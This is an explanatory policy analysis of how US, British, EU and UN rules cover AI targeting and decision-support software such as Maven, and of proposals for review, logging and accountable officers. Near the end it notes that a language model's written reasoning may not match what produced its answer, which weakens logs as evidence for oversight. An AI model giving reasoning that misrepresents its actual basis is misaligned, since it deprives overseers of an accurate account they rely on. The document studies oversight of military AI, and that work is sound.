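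Australia probably comes closest to reviewing these tools. According to *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021), the country has committed to reviewing all new means and methods of warfare. The new part of its guide covers emerging technology in general as well as autonomous weapons. If its lawyers accept McClelland's definition, they should already be reviewing targeting software. However, much of the public account of Australian practice comes from Copeland, and it describes how reviews should work rather than what any of them found.

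Germany uses a different model, though so far only for cyber tools. Its lawyers review these tools during the planning of an operation and combine the review with the duty to take precautions. Vestner and Borgesano think this could work for AI too. It would let lawyers examine a targeting tool together with the people who will use it and the place they will use it, which lawyers at the ministry can't easily do. But a lawyer attached to an operation may have only a few hours and no access to the developers. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review complex AI.

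## What other rules apply, and what would close the gap?

The US rule that comes closest to covering targeting software is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive is mostly about whether a weapon will attack only what its commander intends, whereas a legal review under Article 36 examines whether the weapon is lawful.

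### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also need realistic testing, trained operators, a legal review, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit.

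Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve each one before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised ones that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

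A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covered. Before fielding, the reviewing officials must also confirm that someone is monitoring changes in the weapon's data inputs and use. If these two rules had applied to support software, they would have made drift much easier to notice.

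The directive's rules don't apply to the Maven Smart System (MSS), because the directive expressly excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Officials could decide that MSS is part of a weapon system, since the Pentagon's dictionary defines that term to include related equipment, but there is no public sign that they have.

Even then, MSS would probably not need the senior review. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes software that draws an operator's attention to possible targets and prioritises the selected ones, provided the operator chooses what to attack. If MSS proposes a parked rocket launcher as a target and an officer accepts it after ten seconds, the officer has selected the target, so the system is semi-autonomous. The directive sets no minimum time or evidence for that selection.

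Bringing MSS under the directive would still have some value. Officials are supposed to document why a weapon system doesn't need senior approval, once before development and once before fielding. For MSS, this would have produced dated records of what officials thought the software was for, though outsiders might never have seen them. In 2023 the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

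Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 one official told a reporter that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive contains a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. It also doesn't define "appropriate levels" of judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that the US mission to the United Nations defended this vagueness in 2016 on the grounds that the right level depends on the circumstances. That argument is reasonable for a missile with a single use, but less reassuring for a platform that keeps being put to new uses.

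### The update that was due in September

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and no revised text seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

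NSPM-11 doesn't mention decision support, and officials could cite it to support either widening the directive or cutting it back. It requires AI systems in general, not only weapons, to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and correct them. CSIS takes this as support for extending the directive to software that directs weapons. But the memorandum's first aim is to speed up adoption, and it tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

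Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the update would consider. He worried that the Pentagon would move too fast, and had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS. Michael Horowitz, whose research on automation bias came up earlier, was less concerned. He had worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, and said the current version was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Neither point offers much reassurance about software that the directive excludes.

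A less noticed instruction in NSPM-11 may matter more for decision support. Under it, officials had the same 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems generally, and were to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2025, require extra safeguards when an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. This test is close to decision-relevant autonomy, because it depends on how much the output determines the decision, whatever the software is called. A ranked strike list that an officer approves in seconds would easily meet it. But officials could leave the test out of their policy, because they only have to match the civilian rules "where appropriate".

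NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the accompanying guidance. That guidance presumably includes a framework that barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and overseen by trained staff. That restriction was one of the few American rules aimed at a decision-support function.

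### What Congress has proposed

The House Armed Services Committee tried to deal with decision support directly in its version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The text lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Clark worries mainly that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan, whereas the people on a human planning staff combine many kinds of expertise and check one another.

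The committee's wording would clearly cover MSS and Thunderforge, the Pentagon's tool for drafting war plans. But the word "intended" makes the wording less useful against drift. It would not cover a stock database that nobody meant to influence attacks, even after planners began using the database to choose missiles. Replacing "intended to" with "used to" would fix this, though officials would then have to track how staff use each tool. The text also lets the Pentagon decide what goes in the guidelines, so they could be weak.

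The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on June 10, 2026. Republicans on the committee accepted language that largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text would require that operators be able to supervise and stop the systems it covers, and that those systems keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses in a central repository. The text would also write the directive's review process into law and ban using AI in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not in choosing nuclear targets.

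NOTUS reports that the Senate text would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. This provision is the most relevant to decision support, but it repeats the directive's undefined phrase about human judgment. The text also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

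Individual senators went further. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* compares six bills from May and June 2026. Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence, regardless of how the military bought the system. Elissa Slotkin's would require AI systems for using force to make no more errors than trained people. Early Maven would have failed that standard because it was much worse than human analysts at identifying objects. None of the bills settles how much time and independent information a person needs to be a real check on a system. Just Security doubts that people have meaningful control if they approve only a system's final output without examining the data or steps behind it.

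The fate of both committees' texts is unclear. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version over the war with Iran. The House then passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but it isn't clear whether the bill still included the committee's wording on planning software. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed a bill. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

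Section 1533 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which is already law, instead assigns a team drawn from several Pentagon offices to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay for more testing until that framework is ready. Assessing models avoids the argument over what counts as a weapon, because the same language model can run in both an office assistant and a targeting platform. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to MSS workflows used to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

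An assessment of the model alone would miss much of the risk, though. In the crisis simulations, GPT-5.2's advice on nuclear weapons depended heavily on the instructions and options it was given. The framework would need to test a model inside the tool that staff use.

### Rules with a wider scope

Britain regulates military AI more broadly. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a Ministry of Defence policy from November 2024, covers AI across defence, in office software as well as weapons. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need more senior approval. A maintenance tool would therefore have an assessment on file before anyone used it to plan strikes.

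That solves one of the main problems with American practice, the lack of an earlier decision to revisit, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will revisit the decision. Staff may reasonably rate a parts forecast as low-risk in its first year, but the rating will become wrong if planners later start to rely on the forecast and nobody tells the assessor. JSP 936 is also internal policy, so the ministry can change it without a vote, and outsiders can rarely check how well it works.

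The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, regardless of who made it or what it was first for. If an army adapts a civilian product, that military use falls outside the act, but if a police force later adopts a military system, the act applies. For example, the act bans software that predicts solely from a person's profile whether they will commit a crime, but it would not stop an army from using a similar method to list suspected militants.

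The exclusion exists partly because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A regulator inspecting targeting software would also need secrets that governments don't share even with close allies. But the exclusion rests on the assumption that other law covers military uses, and for decision support that law is mostly the general duties of whoever orders the attack.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain as a whole. The Assembly also asked governments and others for their views, which is why the ICRC made its submission in 2025. A second resolution in late 2025 arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. Both resolutions cover decision support as well as weapons, but neither is binding.

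The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced more detailed texts, which are also voluntary. The one agreed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 affirms human responsibility and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Even a voluntary text can influence the armies of countries that endorse it, and through them what their suppliers build, but only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed this one. The two countries with the most ambitious programmes, the United States and China, did not, although the United States had supported the texts of the two earlier summits.

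| Rule | Force | Target list that a person approves | Repair forecast that affects a strike plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy | Probably outside | Outside |
| House committee text | Would require guidelines | Inside | Inside only if meant for planning |
| JSP 936 | Ministry policy | Inside | Inside |
| EU AI Act | Law | Outside | Outside |
| REAIM text of 2026 | Voluntary | Inside | Inside, in general terms |

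The Air Force's PANDA might count as a planning tool under the House committee's test, because the Air Force advertises PANDA's forecasts for choosing which aircraft fly a mission. The same forecasts would not count if the Air Force advertised them only for saving money.

The longest-running talks are about autonomous weapons. Countries that have joined the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed them since 2013, and since 2016 through a group of government experts. In 2023 the UN set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security wrote in July that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagree about how to define these weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

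The experts were due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not cover most decision-support systems, because a person selects the target when using them. A ban could encourage armies to keep a person to approve what the software proposes, since that would be enough to avoid the ban.

### Treating the command software as the weapon

CSIS would redefine an autonomous weapon system in the directive as any agent that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. CSIS argues that the directive already defines autonomy by what a system does, but people still apply it to drones and missiles because those are visible. When software assigns targets to hundreds of drones, the important choice happens in the software.

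This definition would cover a future version of MSS that sent targets straight to a launcher. But it would not have covered any of the cases described so far, because a person approved the attack in all of them. That includes Lavender, even if officers spent only 20 seconds on each name. CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction, which is much broader than its own definition. Taken literally, that could include a program that allocates bombs among bases.

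The review workload depends on how often the software changes. Suppose a command platform releases a new version every 90 days, and each version changes enough to need a senior review. Three officials would each have to approve every version twice, or about 24 decisions a year for one platform. They would probably start approving versions in batches or declaring most changes minor.

Just Security argues for a smaller revision because the existing definitions mostly work. It says the Pentagon should clarify the difficult parts, such as whether a drone swarm may hunt individual tanks after the formation that an officer selected has broken up. It also calls for the update to explain where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit. These changes would settle some arguments about drones, but the definitions would still exclude advisory tools.

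### Extending the directive to decision support

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose adding AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) to the directive as a separate category, without changing the definition of a weapon. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, and military lawyers would have to review the software as a means or method of warfare.

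Of all the proposals, this one is the most likely to have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because a careful reviewer at any stage could have compared the outdated file with a recent satellite image. If Israel had had a similar rule, such a reviewer would probably also have questioned the names Lavender produced. The proposal would have helped less at Barisha, where the commander had to judge an approaching vehicle during a raid.

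It is also the most demanding proposal. With three half-hour reviews of each target, 1,000 targets a day would take about 125 people working 12-hour shifts. A commander who can't spare them will attack fewer targets a day or lower the standard for a careful review. Retired general Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the tools improve. If software eventually checks old files better than tired analysts do, a fixed rule about human review could lead to more deaths.

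A sensible version of the rule would require more review for targets with less evidence behind them. An air base that analysts have watched for years would need only a check for recent changes, while a building that the software proposed this morning would need a full file. The rule would then take less work to follow, and reviewers could spend more of their time on the targets they know least about.

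### Reviewing a tool when its function changes

The directive's rule on modified weapons could also apply to support software. A new review would begin when staff first use a tool's output to choose a target, a weapon or the time of an attack. This would have triggered a review of Maven in the summer of 2020, when it first sent a target to a rocket launcher, and of Advana when its stock data began to inform decisions about munitions. The Advana review would have given someone a reason to ask why only the financial data had proper checks.

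Reviewers could look for new connections between programs instead of reading every software update. MSS had 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024. If each source's owner spent an hour recording what the data was for, how reliable it was and what MSS would use it for, the total would equal about four and a half weeks of one person's work. The useful records would be the minority showing that a source built for budgeting or repairs had started to feed a targeting screen.

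Connections wouldn't reveal every change, so the rule would also have to cover settings, such as Lavender's threshold, that alter who or what the software proposes. Such a rule is easy to write for a single number but harder for a language model, where a small change to the instructions can alter the plans it suggests.

People in combat may object that a review will delay an urgent fix. The directive's waiver for urgent need is one solution, particularly if each waiver expired after, say, 60 days. A more basic objection, from the design thesis, is that commanders who wanted a targeting tool all along would approve the change. The review would then produce a signed decision and perhaps some conditions, but the tool would stay in use.

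### Keeping records of what the software showed

In 2024 Central Command could not say which of its strikes in Iraq and Syria had used AI. The records described in the Senate committee's text would make it possible to identify such strikes. So would Schiff's bill, which would require detailed records of how the military made decisions and selected targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*.

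A log can record which software version was running, what the software recommended, which alternatives appeared on the screen, what other evidence the officer opened and how long the officer took, though it can't stop a strike. For the Minab strike, a log could show whether anyone looked at a recent image. Just Security noted in August that, according to the latest reporting, commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. With a good log, investigators could check this without relying on officials' memories.

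Logs would also help an army find weak checking before anyone died from it. In the earlier invented example, about 85 per cent of a detection model's alerts were false. If the log showed that reviewers rejected only 5 per cent of all alerts, they could not have been checking properly. An army could also insert known false targets during exercises and count how many of them reviewers approved.

Storing this information costs little compared with the weapons, but securing it could be expensive, because a complete record of how an army picks its targets would be extremely valuable to an enemy. Reading the logs also takes staff, and the Pentagon has been cutting the offices most likely to do it. Officers may also start to open a second image for two seconds just so the log shows they did.

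Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the logs to preserve the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. This would help investigators spot obvious mistakes, such as a wrong date. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer, so a tidy explanation in the log is weak evidence that the recommendation was sound. The sources and the screen are better evidence because an investigator can check them.

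### Naming an accountable officer

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also designate a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. The Pentagon already says that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, but that can mean dozens of people. If one officer had known in advance that they would be accountable for the Minab strike, they might have asked how old the target's file was.

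Appointing an officer is much easier than giving them enough time to do the job. An officer with too little time or no power to refuse becomes a convenient person to blame for faults in the software and the data. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

Whoever approves a strike can't fix the software or its data, so the rule would be fairer if it also named a second person to answer for the tool, including its training data, its threshold and what its users believe it checks. At Central Command, that second person would have had to tell the staff, before the war began, that Maven did not flag old files.
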